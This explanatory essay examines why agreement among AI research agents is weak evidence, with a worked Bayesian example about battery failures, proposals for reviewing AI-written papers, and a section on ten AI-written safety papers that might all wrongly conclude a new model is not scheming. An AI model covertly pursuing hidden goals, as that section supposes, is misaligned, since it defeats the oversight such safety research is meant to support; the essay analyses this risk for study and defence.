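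*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI research systems, concludes that debate among copies of one model is a weak check, because the copies tend to find the same false claims plausible and discussion can make them more confident. Debate is more useful when its result must pass an outside test, as when agents argue over a software repair and then run the repaired code.

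### Checking outside the group

Ding and colleagues rank eight kinds of check by how hard they are to pass without being right. Proof checkers come first, followed by executable tests, then physical experiments and simulators. Agreement between agents is seventh, just above a model's evaluation of its own work. Of the 24 working systems they examined, nine ran a complete research cycle on their own. Only one of the nine had its results confirmed by physical experiment during the cycle, and it predates language-model agents.

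The type of check matters less than whether it could expose the specific error. Simulators rank high on the list, but Kim's simulator accepted a crystal without its ions because the fault was in its input. A proof checker certifies only the formal statement it receives. An experiment can also test a related claim, such as whether moisture can damage a battery cell, when the question is whether it damaged these cells.

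### Five agents and a battery factory

Suppose a factory's battery cells have begun to fail early. Engineers give its records on 2,000 cells to five AI agents, three running on one developer's model and two on another's. All five conclude that moisture is the main cause. Before the investigations, the engineers had put the chance of this at 30%. If they treated the reports as independent and multiplied the odds by 9 for each one, they would now be more than 99.99% sure.

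Instead, the engineers list the ways all five agents could be wrong. The humidity sensor may read high whenever a coating machine overheats, so the records could point to moisture when overheating is the real cause. The engineers think this would mislead all five agents in 10% of cases where moisture is not the cause. Moisture is also a textbook explanation, and they think both models would give it by default in another 5% of those cases. They would have set this second figure higher if all five agents used the same base model. If moisture is the cause, they expect all five agents to find it 80% of the time.

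In 1,000 such factories, moisture would be the cause in 300, and all five agents would say so in 240. In the other 700, the sensor would mislead all five in 70, and habit would mislead them all in 35. Five unrelated mistakes would hardly ever match. The agents would therefore all blame moisture in 345 factories and be right in 240 of them, or about 70%.

The table shows what the engineers could do next. A test passes when it gives the result they would expect if moisture were the cause. The middle columns are their guesses, and the last two follow from Bayes' theorem.

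| Test | Cost | Passes if moisture is the cause | Passes if the sensor misled | Passes if habit misled | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run five more copies | $50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | – |
| Try a third developer's model | $50 | 90% | 90% | 60% | 72% | 53% |
| Shuffle the humidity readings and rerun the agents | $50 | 90% | 90% | 10% | 76% | 38% |
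| Measure moisture in stored cells with another instrument | $2,000 | 90% | 10% | 10% | 95% | 20% |
| Dry half of a new batch, chosen at random | $15,000 | 95% | 5% | 5% | 98% | 11% |

The company has $3,000 for tests and will install a drying system if it is at least 90% sure that moisture is the cause. None of the three $50 tests can make it that sure, because they all use the suspect sensor readings. Even if they ruled out habit completely, moisture would be the cause in only 240 of the remaining 310 cases, or 77%.

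The engineers should therefore buy the new measurements first. These have a 66% chance of passing, and a pass would be enough to justify the drying system. If they fail, it becomes worth paying $50 to shuffle the old readings and find out what went wrong. If the agents stop blaming moisture after the shuffle, the most likely source of the error is the sensor, at 70%. If they still blame moisture, the most likely source is habit, at 77%.

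The engineers should also decide how to analyze the new measurements before seeing them. If they gave the measurements to the same agents, the agents could repeat their answer out of habit. If the chance of that were 90% in the cases where habit had misled the agents, passing the test would raise confidence only to 85%.

Different guesses can change the best order for the tests. If the engineers had just calibrated the sensor, they might put the risk from the sensor at 1% and the risk from habit at 15%. Shuffling the readings would then be the best test to run first, since a pass would raise confidence from 68% to 93%. Planting faults and asking questions with known answers can help replace such guesses with measurements.

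### Reviewing machine science

A journal that receives thousands of AI-written papers cannot design tests for each one, so it needs general rules. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. Reviewers would record their assessments before seeing one another's, and the journal would record which model produced each contribution. The people or organizations that run the agents would bear responsibility, because an agent can be copied or replaced.

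Törnberg would also separate judgments of whether a paper is sound from judgments of whether it is important. Replications and negative results would then be easier to publish. This matters for corroboration because a second test is of little use if nobody hears about it. To supply the extra reviewing, operators would earn credits for adequate reviews and use them to submit papers. Törnberg acknowledges that this could encourage superficial reviews or collusion.

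MoltJournal, a journal for AI agents that Törnberg designed and runs, applies five of the proposal's seven principles. There is no evidence yet that its rules catch more errors. Törnberg suggests giving similar groups of agents different rules and testing each group on papers with known mistakes. Such tests could also help select reviewers, since Gorbett and colleagues found that model family poorly predicts which models share errors.

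### Ten safety papers with one assumption

Shared errors are especially dangerous when a body of research has to support a single decision. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines plans to have AI agents do much of the research into whether the next, more capable model is safe. In its hypothetical example, ten AI-written papers each present evidence that the new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, they could all be wrong for the same reason.

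Suppose the risk of scheming was 20% before the papers, and each paper halves the odds if we treat it as independent. Ten papers would then reduce the risk to about 0.02%. But if there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence, the risk is about 2%, some 80 times higher. More papers based on the theory would hardly reduce it.

Bowkis and colleagues trace such shared uncertainty to the agents' common training, biases that human reviewers share, and common research methods. They also warn that a group of papers can be related even if no two of them are. For example, if someone tosses two coins and places a third heads up only when the first two differ, any two of the coins are independent, but together they determine the third, so measuring correlations pair by pair would miss the relationship.

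In most sciences, later work can expose such mistakes, but here the mistake might come to light only after developers had released a dangerous model. Bowkis and colleagues suggest mapping which papers depend on which assumptions with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that assigns probabilities to connected claims. The map can include only assumptions that someone has noticed. They also propose that an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, so that people have less to check. These studies would be scored by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. Both ideas are proposals for research, and the paper doesn't measure how strongly the errors in real AI-written safety studies are correlated.

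### What independence costs

Keeping agents apart sacrifices some of the benefits of collaboration, which can be large. In the puzzle games that Park and colleagues used, teams that shared their work solved far more than the best of five separate agents. A reasonable compromise is to seal only the first reports and let the agents work together afterwards.

Separate agents also repeat one another's work. Gao and Xiao used 450 agent runs to study one dataset. In their later procedure, one agent lists the choices, and each paper takes eight sessions.

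Variety may also mean including weaker models, which make mistakes of their own. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* found that weaker models were worse at judging other agents' arguments. A weak model may still be worth including if its mistakes differ from those of the other models and people can easily check its objections. In the battery example, an objection that led the engineers to inspect the sensor would be valuable even if the model that raised it were usually wrong.
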